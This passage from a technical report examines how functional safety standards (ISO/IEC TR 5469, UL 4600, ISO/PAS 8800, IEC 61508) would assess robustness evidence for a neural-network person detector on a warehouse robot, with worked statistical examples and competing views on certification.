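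| Low | Cross-validation | Trains the network several times, holds back a different part of the data each time, and tests on that part |
| Low | Randomized training | Adds random variation during training, for example by switching off parts of the network |
| Low | Model size exploration | Tries networks of several sizes and prefers a smaller one that still meets the other objectives |
| Middle | Adversarial training | Trains the network on images altered to fool it, together with the correct answers |
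| Middle | Smoothing | Makes the output change more gradually, for example by combining the results for many noisy copies of an image |
| Middle | Adversarial example tests | Searches for small alterations that cause a miss, or tests whether a separate check recognises altered images |
| High | Maximum safe radius | Works out how far an image can change before the network's answer changes |
| High | Formally checked robust training and smoothing | Trains or smooths the network so that a mathematical proof limits the effect of small changes |

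The maximum safe radius can be written as a formula. For an image *x* in which the detector correctly reports a worker,

*r*(*x*) = the smallest ‖*x′* − *x*‖ for which *s*(*x′*) < *τ*

where *x′* is an altered version of the image, *s* and *τ* are again the score for the worker and the threshold, and the double bars are a measure of the difference between two images, such as the largest change in any pixel. The detector keeps reporting the worker as long as the change is smaller than *r*.

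Testing can give an upper bound on this number, and formal proof can give a lower bound. If a tester makes the detector miss a person by changing each pixel by at most 6 of the 255 brightness steps, the radius is at most 6. If a formal method proves that no change of up to 2 steps causes a miss, the radius is more than 2. The adversarial tests at the middle level give only the upper bound, which can make a detector look more robust than it is, because a better search might find a miss at 3.

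The measures at the low level are mostly good training practice and provide little evidence about a new site. Cross-validation on images from one warehouse tests the network on other images from that warehouse, so it would not show whether the network relies on vests that everyone there wears. According to the annex, general precautions like these are often sufficient for less demanding applications, whereas the high level calls for some numerical or formal analysis of stability.

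Annex C does not tie its levels to safety integrity levels or performance levels. The maker of the warehouse robot, which needs PL d, could therefore argue for either the middle or the high level, though only the high level includes a proof. The annex also gives no minimum for the safe radius, and Annex A describes formal verification as hardly possible for a whole AI system. A maker who chose the high level would have to decide which part of the system to verify and how large the radius must be. The annex calls robustness in machine learning "currently a difficult problem".

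### The warehouse robot in Annex B

Annex B.3 contains an example very similar to the warehouse robot. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition describes an autonomous platform that carries materials around an industrial warehouse and falls under ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless trucks. Its software for navigation and communication with the fleet management system is separate from its safety functions. These include an emergency stop, a protective stop and a speed limit, and only the protective stop uses machine learning.

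Cameras around the robot send images to a neural network, which estimates the distance at each pixel to produce a depth image. Other software turns this into a three-dimensional view of the scene and checks whether anything violates the safety conditions. If so, it sends a protective stop to the motor. ISO/IEC TR 5469 assumes that each camera performs the safety function on its own, so the example does not rely on one camera to correct another.

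A depth network only has to estimate roughly how far away people are, not recognise them, which could make it less dependent on how they dress or kneel. Its dangerous failure is overestimating the distance. If a worker is 1.1 metres away and the network estimates 2.3 metres, a check for anything within 2 metres will miss them, and the robot will keep going.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 rates the network at usage level A1 because the network can make decisions automatically in a safety system. It then lists six properties as questions. The question for domain shift is what happens if the warehouse robot's workplace differs from the training environment. The question for robustness is how well the network withstands perturbations from causes such as hardware, surroundings, operational changes and ageing. This question does not mention malicious perturbations, although the robustness question for the car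 in the same annex expressly includes them.

A table marks the stages at which each property matters. It has 12 marks in all, and the annex works out only one of them, verifiability at the output stage. Four questions make up this analysis:

| Question | Criteria or evidence in the example |
|---|---|
| How does one assess the network's performance? | Performance indicators for single pixels, images, sequences of images and whole datasets |
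| How does that performance relate to existing safety standards? | Documents that trace each requirement |
| How does one know that the verification is accurate? | Test plans, independent review, statistical analysis, qualified tools and an analysis of how the process could fail |
| When is verification complete? | Test plans, stopping criteria set in advance and an analysis of how the process could fail |

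The indicators for sequences are useful for the warehouse robot, which can tolerate scattered misses but not six in a row. However, the annex gives no values for them or for the other criteria in the example. It does not specify how large a pixel's distance error may be, or how many bad images in a sequence are too many.

For the remaining properties, the annex states only that the same analysis is applied and identifies methods that satisfy each of them. On this basis it puts the network in Class II. These properties include domain shift and robustness, which are behind the two objections to certifying person detection. The classification therefore rests on analysis that the annex doesn't show, though the annex presents it as an example and not as proof that such a robot is safe.

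The table also has some oddities. It marks robustness at the data and output stages but not at the training stage, although most of the measures in Annex C apply during training. It marks domain shift at the training and output stages but not at the data stage, where developers decide which places to photograph. The sixth property is transparency in the text but explainability in the table.

A developer could complete at least part of the analysis. For robustness at the output stage, one question might be what happens as a lens clouds with age. The method could be to blur the test images by stated amounts, and the criterion could be that the network never places a person more than half a metre too far away. The robot could still stop in time with that error, because it has 0.8 metres to spare. Domain shift is harder because a developer can't photograph warehouses that haven't been built yet.

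### The successor and the new edition of IEC 61508

ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification to follow TR 5469, which, unlike a technical report, may contain requirements. The specification, TS 22440, is titled *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Part 1 covers requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. ISO and IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024. According to the *New Work Item Proposal* published by BSI, the British standards body, experts from the AI committee and the functional safety committee are writing the series in a joint working group. Egawa and Mariani describe a looser arrangement for TR 5469, a liaison with the team that maintains IEC 61508.

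The German standards body DIN describes Part 1 as setting requirements on properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures, for the same three uses of AI that TR 5469 covers. Developers are to use it with the applicable functional safety standards. The drafters have to do more than change "is" to "shall", because some of TR 5469's wording is too vague for a requirement under the ISO/IEC drafting rules. Criterion c, for example, is that the test data are "sufficiently large and sufficiently diverse".

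The series is still some way from publication. The latest recorded stage for Part 3 is a committee draft, whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

IEC is replacing the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. Voting on Part 1 of the new edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. According to IEC's list of changes, the scope now clarifies the position of AI, which the standard calls "software technology class".

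Under the draft scope that BSI put out for comment, IEC 61508 would apply to Class I algorithms as it stands, and to Class II algorithms in combination with the additional requirements of TS 22440. The scope does not mention Class III, so a network in that class would have no route to conformity. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 4 adds definitions of the classes. IEC's list of changes to Part 3, which covers software, does not mention AI. The 2025 draft of Part 3 has an annex on "data driven systems", but the annex's headings in IEC's table of contents refer to software with configurable parameters, not to trained networks.

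If the final text keeps the draft wording and the warehouse robot's detector is Class II, the detector will need both documents. If IEC publishes the new edition before TS 22440 is ready, the edition will refer developers of Class II systems to requirements that don't exist yet.

A note in the draft scope adds that a safety integrity level can apply to the hardware that runs algorithms of any class, including Class III. So a supplier could truthfully offer a SIL 2 computer for a network that no known method can make safe enough, because the rating would cover only the computer's own failures.

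## The safety cases asked for by UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

In TR 5469, an overall argument connects the developer's acceptance criteria to a tolerable risk. UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 make that argument the main thing a developer must produce. UL 4600 calls it a safety case, which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) summarises as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. ISO/PAS 8800 calls it an assurance argument and limits it to the AI in a road vehicle.

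Neither document contains a test for a person detector to pass. UL states that UL 4600 has no pass/fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk. Philip Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, "We're standardizing the safety case." ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) explains in its introduction that AI has too many uses and changes too fast for anyone to write detailed requirements that would reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, so each project needs its own argument.

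### An argument for the warehouse robot

In a safety case, the developer makes one broad claim, breaks it into narrower claims, explains why the narrower claims together establish the broad one, and supports the narrowest with evidence. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), who presented UL 4600 to a US partnership on mine automation, summarized a safety case as three questions: what "safe" means, why the developers think the system is safe, and where the data are.

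For the warehouse robot, the top claim might be that the robot stops before it hits anyone in its path, except at an acceptably low rate. The table breaks this claim down, using invented figures.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| If the detector reports a person at 1.25 metres or more, the robot stops in time | Braking tests with a full load | The floor is dry and nobody overloads the robot |
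| The detector reports at least 999 in 1,000 people by that distance | 3,000 staged encounters without a failure | The staged encounters resemble those in daily use |
| The robot works only within its domain | Light readings, access records, and a map that leaves out the cold store | The description of the domain includes everything that affects the detector |
| The camera and computer rarely break down | Failure rates from component tables | The temperature stays within the suppliers' limits |

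The top claim follows only if all four sub-claims hold and no other is needed. None of the four covers a dirty lens, for example. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) calls such gaps assurance deficits and traces them to weak evidence, an incomplete breakdown of a claim, or an assumption that stops being true once the machine is in use.

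Both objections to certifying person detection challenge the assumptions in the right-hand column. A worker in a patched vest is unlike anyone in the staged encounters, and distribution shift often comes from a condition that nobody thought to include in the domain description. A test report alone could omit these assumptions, but the safety case at least puts them in writing, where an assessor can ask what supports them.

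### Prompts in UL 4600

UL 4600 runs to nearly 300 pages, mostly because of its lists. Chapters 5 to 17 set out what a safety case must contain in numbered clauses, each with a set of "prompt elements", which are topics the developer might otherwise forget. Mobility Engineering gives the examples of lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads lying on a freshly paved black road.

Each prompt is graded mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Ratiu and colleagues also list "pitfall" as a label. One highly recommended prompt is to add up the risks from all hazards instead of judging each separately. A required one is to consider whether a software update calls for new safety indicators.

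According to the scope clause in UL (2023), the product doesn't have to work in every situation listed in the prompts, but the developer has to consider all the prompts and argue that the risk is acceptable despite them. Often the easiest way to do this is to exclude a situation from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the product is meant to work. The developer then has to argue that the exclusion does not itself create an unacceptable risk.

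In UL's example, a company excludes snow from its vehicle's domain, but unforecast snow can still fall during a trip. The company therefore argues in its safety case that the vehicle can stop in its lane despite the snow, and gives evidence that such snowfall will be rare enough in that town that the added risk from vehicles stopped in traffic is acceptable.

The maker of the warehouse robot could exclude the cold store in the same way. It would then have to argue that the robot stays out, and explain what happens when somebody props the freezer door open and mist drifts into the next aisle. Excluding kneeling workers would be much harder to defend in a building with low shelves. UL 4600 requires a developer to justify a narrow domain, which ISO/IEC 24029-2 does not.

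Working through every prompt doesn't guarantee a good safety case. UL calls its requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects design teams to add their own topics.

### Machine learning, sensors and data

Chapter 8 of UL 4600 covers sensing, perception and machine learning. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) examines the claim, set out in this chapter, that a product perceives its surroundings acceptably well. The developer must support this claim with at least a false negative rate and a false positive rate. For the warehouse robot, these are the rates at which it misses people and reports people who aren't there. The review used the text that UL (2019) put to the vote, most of which went unchanged into the first edition.

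A developer who followed only ISO/IEC 24029 could prove that a detector's output is stable without stating how many people it misses. UL 4600 requires the developer to state this, but it sets no limit on either rate.

The scope clause lists other problems that the safety case has to address. Sensor data may be inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Training and test data may be biased, and simulations may be inexact. Conditions can also change over the product's life, including the kinds of objects around it and how people behave. In the warehouse, the operator might issue new uniforms, or order pickers might start riding scooters. The list includes malicious physical acts, although UL leaves most of information security to other standards.

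The developer can largely choose how to do all this. UL 4600 requires certain working documents, such as a hazard log, but it prescribes no overall design process and accepts any reasonable method of finding hazards.

### Safety performance indicators

A safety case describes the product before release, when some of its assumptions are still predictions. UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to find out why.

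Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions, while leading indicators count warning signs, such as unexpected switches to a fail-safe mode. UL 4600 does not allow a developer to rely on lagging indicators alone, and one of its prompts highly recommends checking the predictions made from leading indicators against later data from the lagging ones.

Late detections are a natural leading indicator for the warehouse robot. If the detector first reports a person at 1.4 metres, the robot still stops in time, but two more misses in a row would have led to a collision. The maker could count how often the detector first reports someone at under 1.5 metres when they had been in view since 2 metres. Suppose the detector is late for 0.1 percent of standing people and 5 percent of crouching people, and the robot meets 500 people a day. A warehouse where 1 percent of them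 crouch will average roughly three late reports every four days, and one where 30 percent crouch will average about eight a day. An alarm set at four or more late reports a day would have about a 95 percent chance of going off on the first day in the second warehouse, and would go off by mistake two or three times a year in the first.

This answers part of the distribution-shift objection, because it works even if nobody had thought of crouching. However, the alarm goes off only after the robot has been driving among crouching workers for a day. The count also leaves out anyone the detector never reports, so a worker whose vest hides them completely would not raise it. To count such people, the maker needs a second source of information, such as a bumper switch or an employee who reviews the video.

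Ratiu and colleagues point out that an indicator can disprove a claim, when its threshold is crossed, but can't prove one. They add that a large safety case has too many claims for each to have an indicator, and that warnings may come too late to act on. They propose a second layer of monitoring, which they call meta-SPIs. One of these goes off when losses occur without a warning from any lower-level indicator, a sign that the set of indicators is inadequate. The proposal is an initial one, and because this particular alarm is triggered only by a loss, it can improve protection only for people exposed to the system after that loss.

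When an indicator goes off, possible responses range from lowering the speed or closing off an area to withdrawing the whole fleet. The developer may also have to correct the safety case, the software or the training data.

### Who checks the safety case

Conformity with UL 4600 requires two assessments. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, experts within the development team examine the technical substance. An independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and whether each claim can be traced to its evidence. The assessor reports how far the developer has met the standard without revealing the contents of the safety case, which the developer need not make public.

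The independent assessor may be an employee of the company, although Koopman encourages developers to bring in an outside body. There is no special certificate, and "the only people that know about it are the people in the room," Koopman told Mobility Engineering. A robot maker could therefore conform to UL 4600 without certification in the usual sense, and a buyer who wants a third party's confirmation has to ask for it.

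Suppose a safety case claims, as evidence of robustness, that 3,000 staged encounters are representative, and cites a report on how the staff chose them. An auditor can confirm that the report exists and that the claim refers to it. The technical question of whether the encounters resemble a night shift in December falls mainly to colleagues of the people who made the claim.

### Editions, and use in a warehouse

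UL published the first edition of UL 4600 in April 2020, after a panel of 31 experts approved it. The second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised requirements including those for sensors, object tracking and assessment. The third, published in March 2023, added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL originally expected to update the standard about once a year, but in June 2026 the American National Standards Institute's shop still listed the third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent.

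UL 4600 covers vehicles that can operate without human supervision, which includes driverless warehouse robots. UL names mining, agriculture and maintenance as possible uses. A robot maker can therefore apply the standard, but would have to adapt it considerably. Its main example is self-driving road vehicles, so many of its prompts concern things like lane markings, and the maker would have to add prompts about forklifts, falling crates and workers reaching out from between shelves.

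UL 4600 leaves product-specific requirements out of its scope, and UL expects future standards to tailor it to particular products. The maker would still need ISO 3691-4 for matters such as the brakes, and would use UL 4600 to argue that the detector can be trusted to control them.

### From a missed detection back to its cause

ISO/PAS 8800 applies only to road vehicles, but its method transfers easily to the warehouse robot. ISO published it in December 2024 and registered a multi-part revision in 2026. Publicly available specifications have a six-year limit, which the current document reaches at the end of 2030.

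ISO/PAS 8800 builds on two older standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken chip. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, where nothing has broken but the specification is incomplete or the technology isn't good enough. A circumstance that turns such a weakness into dangerous behaviour is called a triggering condition. ISO/PAS 8800 extends this scheme to AI with a model of causes and effects, in which the AI's own shortfall is called an output insufficiency. It leaves the hazard analysis to the older standards.

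Applied to the warehouse, the chain might look like this:

1. The developers collected few images of kneeling workers. This is the root cause.
2. The trained network recognises kneeling people poorly, which is a functional insufficiency.
3. A worker kneels at a low shelf, which is the triggering condition.
4. The detector reports nobody. This is the output insufficiency.
5. The robot keeps driving, which is the hazardous behaviour, and may injure the worker.

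Engineers can follow the chain backward from a hazard, asking which outputs could cause it and what would produce those outputs, or forward from a miss found in testing, asking whether it could lead to an injury. Missing a worker who is 5 metres away and walking off is the same kind of error as missing the one at the shelf, but it doesn't endanger anybody.

### Deriving the safety requirements

Clause 9 turns this analysis into requirements on the AI. Hawkins (2025) restates the main obligations in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example published by BSI. The developer must define the AI's input space, which corresponds to the domain in ISO/IEC 24029. Every refined requirement must trace either to a cause of an insufficiency or to something outside the AI, such as a safety requirement on the whole vehicle or a critical scenario. The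 developer must also justify these requirements as reasonable for achieving safety.

Clause 9.5.4 covers limiting how often output insufficiencies occur, and clause 9.5.5 covers designing metrics, measurements and thresholds. For the robot, such a requirement could be that the detector finds a kneeling worker within 2 metres in a stated share of images, in light between 50 and 500 lux. The share has to come from the project, because the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 rules out detailed requirements that would suit every application.

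If the AI meets a requirement in only part of its input space, the developer has to report this to the engineers responsible for the larger system. For example, if the detector performs well in light above 100 lux but badly in dimmer light, the robot's designers can then fit a lamp, halve the robot's speed in dark aisles or keep it out of them. This duty to report is one of the more useful parts of the document because it makes someone responsible for dealing with a known weakness.

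### Architecture, data and verification

Under clause 10 of ISO/PAS 8800, the developer has to justify the choice of AI technology, take enough design or development measures to meet the requirements, and argue that those measures are effective. The developer must also examine how the computer used for development differs from the one in the vehicle. Annex G gives examples of measures, under headings that in ISO's August 2024 draft include redundant architectures, data from outside the training distribution, distributional shift, robust learning, data augmentation and monitoring of the surroundings. The annex is informative, so a developer can conform without using any particular measure.

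Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 requires a safety analysis of the dataset, much as if it were a component. The developer looks for flaws in the data, works out what caused them and whether they could violate a safety requirement, and specifies countermeasures. If all the pictures of kneeling workers come from the day shift, for example, the developer has to notice this and either collect pictures at night or find another remedy. TR 5469 describes similar checks on data, but only as good practice.

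Clause 12 requires verification to produce evidence that the AI meets its safety requirements and confidence that it does nothing unintended. Each test case for an AI component needs a pass/fail criterion. Developers choose the cases with established techniques, such as testing the edges of a range and guessing from experience where errors are likely. They test the components separately where they can, then the integrated AI system, and then check that the AI performs its function in the vehicle.

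These tests cover the specified input space. Clause 14, on measures during operation, addresses whether the detector generalises beyond it. The clause covers collecting field data, periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument, and retraining. ISO's introduction mentions Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029 as an example of further guidance on particular safety properties. Part 1 surveys methods for measuring robustness but does not require any level of it.

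### BSI's worked example

Hawkins applies the method to a neural network that finds road signs in a self-driving car's camera images. The example leaves out some requirements of ISO/PAS 8800 and assumes that other work covers hardware failures. Its steps would be much the same for a person detector.

The example starts at the level of the vehicle, where an analysis under ISO 26262 limits how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. The example does not give this limit. The engineers derive three safety requirements (SR) for the network from the limit, the number of signs on the road, the camera's frame rate and the braking distance. They then translate the safety requirements into two machine learning requirements (MLR) that developers can train and test against.

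| Requirement | Content |
|---|---|
| SR1 | Detect stop signs on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95 percent of frames where one is within 80 metres |
| SR2 | Report no stop sign where there is none, apparently in more than 99 percent of frames (the wording is ambiguous) |
| SR3 | Place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position |
| MLR1 | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs |
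| MLR2 | Maintain that score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage |

SR1 allows all the misses to fall on the same sign. If twenty signs were each in view for equally long, a network that detected nineteen of them in every frame and never detected the twentieth would satisfy it. The safety of a car at a junction, or of a robot near a worker, depends on whether the misses fall on the same sign or person. Hawkins notes that the system's designer can specify how many frames with a detection the vehicle needs for each sign, but SR1 as written doesn't include that condition.

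Mean average precision combines several qualities into one score. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the network reports. As the threshold for reporting falls, recall rises and precision usually drops, and average precision is the area under the curve that plots one against the other:

AP = ∫ *p*(*r*) d*r*, for *r* from 0 to 1

where *p* is the precision at recall *r*. A report counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true one sufficiently, so the score also depends on position. The mean is taken over the types of sign, and for stop signs alone it is simply the AP.

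A high AP does not guarantee the recall that SR1 requires. A network that finds 90 percent of stop signs, never finds the rest and raises no false alarms has an AP of 0.90. It passes MLR1 while missing twice as many signs as SR1 allows. Hawkins recognises that developers must justify the threshold against all three safety requirements, but the only check described in any detail concerns position. That check is meant to show that any box too inaccurate to count as correct in the score also breaks SR3, whereas safety requires that any box that breaks SR3 also counts as incorrect. For a protective stop, where a miss is much worse than a false alarm, a separate limit on misses would be safer than a score that combines the two.

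Data come next. The developers have about 52,000 images with 43 types of sign, all taken in Germany, although the car will drive in Britain. They set five data requirements (DR):

- **DR1.** The images must be representative of those from the car's own camera. A different camera took them, but it has comparable performance and the same resolution.
- **DR2.** All signs must be ones found on UK roads, so the developers remove images with irrelevant German signs.
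- **DR3.** Each box must contain the entire sign, even the hidden part. The developers train the annotators and check random samples.
- **DR4.** Each type of sign must have the same number of images. The developers merge rare wildlife warnings into one type and discard surplus speed limits.
- **DR5.** The data must include each viable combination of the conditions in MLR2. There are too few images of heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones, using generative AI for rain and glare and simple mathematical models for fog.

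DR5 is the most demanding. The six conditions have three or four levels each, which gives 1,728 combinations. With 43 types of sign, that makes 74,304 cases, more than the number of images. DR5 covers only "viable" combinations, which excludes the impossible ones, but many of the rest can have only a few real images or none. For a person detector, combinations of posture, clothing, distance and light would multiply in the same way.

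The developers then train many candidate networks, starting from a network that had worked on a self-driving truck. They keep those that meet MLR1 and MLR2 on test images held back from training, and choose the one with the best trade-off between misses and false alarms. People outside the development team assemble a separate set of images for verification. They add extreme conditions and combinations known to be difficult, such as fog with a half-hidden sign in low light. The listed conditions do not include patterns designed to fool the network.

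To measure robustness, the testers use DeepCert, a method that combines testing with formal verification. They add more and more artificial haze until the network no longer meets its requirement. The chosen network's score stays at 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

It is hard to tell whether this is a pass. MLR2 covers fog from "none" to "high", but the example doesn't state what level of fog a haze of 0.5 represents. The testers also want to show that the network sees stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver, but the example gives no result for drivers. Hawkins describes it as one round of what would normally be many, and suggests that the findings might lead the engineers to restrict the car to driving in fog up to a certain level. That would be a sensible use of the result, but the difficulty would then be in measuring the fog.

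### Who decides how much evidence is enough

In both documents the developer chooses how much robustness evidence to provide, but the basis for that choice differs. Under UL 4600, as Koopman and Widen point out, the creator of the safety case defines what "safe" means. A product is safe if its risk is acceptable, and the safety case also defines "acceptable". UL places the level of risk society should accept outside the standard's scope.

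ISO/PAS 8800 ties the thresholds to an analysis of the whole vehicle under ISO 26262, which defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, judged by society's moral concepts. Those concepts don't supply a number either, so the engineers still have to pick one. Because they have to pick it for the vehicle, where it represents injuries, and then derive the network's thresholds from it, a lax figure is easier to recognise.

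The safety case sketched for the warehouse robot shows the difference. Its second sub-claim is that the detector reports at least 999 in 1,000 people in time. This claim is supported by 3,000 encounters and could pass an audit for completeness and traceability, but at 500 encounters a day it allows the robot to fail to stop for someone every other day on average.

Suppose the maker instead works down from a target, the lenient end of PL d, which is one dangerous failure in a million hours. If the robot's 500 daily encounters are spread over 16 hours, this target allows about one failure in 31 million encounters. To show this by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, the maker would need more than 90 million encounters without a failure, which would take one robot about 500 years.

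## Three views on what meeting the standards would show

No robot maker will stage 90 million encounters, so an assessor has to judge a declared domain, a few thousand encounters, some perturbation tests, perhaps some proofs, and an argument that connects them. Engineers disagree about what this evidence can show. Some think it can support certification as long as the detector stays within its domain. Others doubt that any amount of it can show that a network meets an integrity level. Still others would base the claim on a different sensor or a monitor, so that less depends on the network. ISO/IEC TR 5469 contains support for all three positions, and some authors hold more than one.

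### Charging the network's errors to the failure budget

TR 5469 allows a neural network to be used in a safety function if additional methods can reduce the risk enough, and it treats its example of a warehouse robot as such a case. A maker who accepts this reasoning still has to decide how the network's errors count towards a SIL or PL.

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Braband of the railway manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Schäbe of the certifier TÜV Rheinland, proposed an answer. They regard a trained network as a statistical model, like a straight line fitted to data points but far more complicated. Conventional software has only systematic faults, which good practice reduces to a negligible level, but a network keeps making errors at some rate even if its developers do everything right. Braband and Schäbe propose treating these errors as random failures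 and counting them toward the limit that IEC 61508 sets for such failures.

Their example is deliberately simple. A classifier sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured number, which follows a normal distribution in each group. Mistaking a left object for a right one is dangerous, and the probability of this error is

*α* = 1 − Φ((*z* − *m*) / *σ*)

where *z* is the cut-off, *m* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the left group, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The developer knows *m* and *σ* only from a sample. The calculation therefore uses the least favourable values within their confidence intervals and adds 2*γ*, where *γ* is the probability that a true value lies outside its interval.

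A SIL 1 function that rarely has to act may fail on at most one demand in ten. Braband and Schäbe allocate half of this failure probability to the hardware and half to the classifier, so that *α* + 2*γ* = 0.05, for instance with *α* = 0.025 and *γ* = 0.0125. If the developer knew *m* and *σ* exactly, a cut-off 1.96 standard deviations above the mean would be enough. With a sample of 100 objects, the cut-off has to be about 2.56 estimated standard deviations above the mean, and with 10,000 objects about 2.01. Developers with less data therefore have to set a higher cut-off, which is one of the method's strengths.

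The warehouse robot needs a much lower failure probability. Its protective stop works all day, and even the lenient end of PL d allows only about one failure in 31 million encounters. If the network is allowed half of those failures and its scores for people follow a normal distribution, the threshold would have to be about 5.5 standard deviations below the average score. A few thousand encounters can't show whether the distribution is still normal that far from the average. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it assumes the true model is known, which a developer would have to justify in practice.

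Braband and Schäbe also warn against trusting a summary score. Francis Anscombe constructed four small data sets whose usual statistics agree to at least two decimal places, although a straight line suits only one of them. They therefore want the assessor to examine the model itself, and suggest limiting critical systems to types of model that make this easier. Every copy of the system must also work in an environment similar to the one it learned in. This partly addresses the problem that a detector's miss rate depends on where it works, but only if someone can establish that two warehouses are similar.

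The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 marks AI as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. Braband and Schäbe reply that this entry concerns AI that corrects faults in a running control system, not AI that performs the function itself.

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 cites their paper for a similar assessment, but leaves out the step of counting errors against the budget. Another clause comes close to including that step by having developers derive an acceptable failure rate from the target for the whole system when they cannot prove that a core function works. The report acknowledges that this method gives only a confidence limit on the error rate, not a hard upper limit, and that the confidence limit depends on the test data being similar enough to the data in use.

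Braband and Schäbe consider it hard to gather enough evidence from service records, because they put the requirement at 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. A fleet of 100 warehouse robots running 16 hours a day would need about five years to reach the SIL 1 figure, and retraining the network during that time would weaken the evidence.

The paper ends with a problem for other researchers. They are given points in a plane that belong to two groups, without knowing what produced them, and must find assumptions under which someone can make a safety argument that meets a standard such as IEC 61508. The two authors conclude that if nobody can do this for points in a plane, at least some classes of AI are unusable in safety functions.

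In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) make a more practical case for certification. They take a person detector through requirements, data collection, choice of algorithm, evaluation and mitigation. They see this process as a route to dependable detection, although technical and legislative obstacles still keep such detectors out of safety-critical use. A sound process also doesn't guarantee a low error rate. *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, a bachelor's thesis by Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026), applied principles from ISO 13849-1 and ISO/PAS 8800 to an access control network whose best accuracy was 97 percent, in one static setting.

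### Certified cameras that use learned perception

At least one company already has a certificate. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced that the Czech company's NeuraSafe camera sensor had achieved SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508. It called the sensor the first of its kind to do so. When the sensor detects a person in a critical zone, it can stop a machine, keep the machine from starting or warn the operator.

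The Czech trade weekly Technický týdeník names TÜV as the certifier. It reports that the AI recognises people and body parts, and distinguishes people from materials and trucks. The robot slows down when a person enters an outer zone and stops when they enter an inner zone. The learned part therefore does the same job as the warehouse robot's detector.

Neither account gives a miss rate, describes the test images, mentions adversarial patches or explains how TÜV treated the network's misses. TÜV may have counted them against the failure budget, as Braband and Schäbe propose, or it may have rated the electronics and conventional software and assessed detection separately. The certificate shows that a camera with learned person detection can obtain a SIL, but outsiders can't tell from these accounts how much robustness evidence supports it. SIL 1 also allows ten times as many dangerous failures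 per hour as SIL 2, which is equivalent to the warehouse robot's PL d. Invanta says it is working on higher levels.

The German company LUIS has a different kind of certificate for its EDGE AI camera, which uses deep learning to detect people around construction and work machines. BG BAU, the German accident insurer for the construction industry, certified the camera in March 2025 under its testing principles GS-Bau-70 and GS-Bau-71. Passing these tests is not the same as achieving a SIL or PL.

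### Why more testing might not be enough

The most sceptical position is that no amount of robustness evidence can support an integrity claim, because tests can cover only a sample of the possible inputs and there is no specification to check the network against. Much of the argument comes from the National Academies. The training data that stand in for a specification are always incomplete, so safety depends on assuming that the network behaves smoothly. If an input lies between two training examples, the network's response should lie between the correct responses to those examples. For example, a detector trained on workers at 1 metre and 2 metres should also find one at 1.5 metres. Some learning algorithms have inherent difficulty interpolating in this way.

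With conventional software, testers can work from the description of the problem and from the structure of the program. As the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 explains, the two correspond to some degree, which makes testing efficient. Most AI that learns from data lacks this correspondence, so if a system passes a test with a kneeling worker, it is unclear which other cases that result applies to.

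More tests reduce the sampling error, but they don't help with conditions that are missing from the tests. Suppose a share *ε* of encounters in use involves such conditions, and the detector misses a share *q* of the people in them. The overall miss rate is then

*p*(use) = (1 − *ε*) · *p*(test) + *ε* · *q*

Testing provides information about *p*(test) but not *q*. Even if *p*(test) is zero and *q* is only 1 percent, the warehouse robot meets its target of one failure in 31 million encounters only if *ε* is at most about 3 in a million. At 500 encounters a day, that allows one unfamiliar encounter roughly every 20 months, a limit the robot could exceed on the first morning that people wear new uniforms.

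*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) describes the same limit for networks that detect objects with lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. One statistical method sets a detector's threshold so that an error rate stays below a target with a stated probability. This guarantee holds only for data with the same mix of distances, weather and locations as the data used to set the threshold. The example of a statistical argument in ISO 21448 assumes a single environment and does not address others. The paper proposes testing whether a target met under one condition is also met under another, and the result can be "not determined". A robot maker could use such a test for a second warehouse, but would first need recordings from there.

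A network could instead detect novel inputs, but the National Academies point out a paradox in developing such a detector. Engineers need examples of novel inputs, but once they have them, they will usually want to train the main network on them, which makes them no longer novel. Engineers can hold some examples back for testing, but the result is valid only if those examples are typical of future surprises, and nobody can check this before deployment.

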